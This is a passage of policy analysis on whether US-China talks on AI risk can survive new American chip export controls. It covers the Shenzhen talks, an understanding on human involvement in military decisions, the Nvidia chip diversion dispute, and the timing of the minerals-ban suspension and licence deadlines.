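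Talks on AI risk can therefore survive new chip controls, at least for a while, so Washington doesn't necessarily have to choose between the two. But this doesn't show that the controls helped. In Shenzhen, Beijing didn't accept any limit on its models that it had refused in September. The one new item was an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, reported by Bessent, who said it had nothing to do with competition.

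Beijing also had reasons to keep talking that had little to do with AI. The trade truce was close to expiring, and another summit was a few weeks away. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that "Trump is Xi's best option" for stopping further controls. Trump had encouraged that hope. CNA reports that he suggested China might be able to buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years. On November 23 he also helped Jensen Huang, a leading opponent of chip controls, return as head of Nvidia. A government that expects the controls to loosen can stay polite and wait, with little reason to accept a limit.

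The dispute may still have damaged the AI talks. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of safety talks, because Beijing saw officials in Washington fighting one another and did not know whom to talk to. That is one analyst's guess, but it suggests that any strategy based on pressure can fail if Beijing doubts that the person making the offer can deliver it.

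The strategies have barely been tested. The gap has not grown to 18 months, so nobody knows how Beijing would behave if it did, and Washington has not offered to lift a control in return for a shared pace. Beijing's restraint is also provisional. It extended the suspension of its minerals export ban by only two months, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund stressed in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The day after Beijing announced the extension, Washington proposed a new 20% tariff on China. Overseas data centers that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license. The minerals suspension ends on January 27, so Beijing can decide whether to retaliate before most of its companies have lost any computing power.
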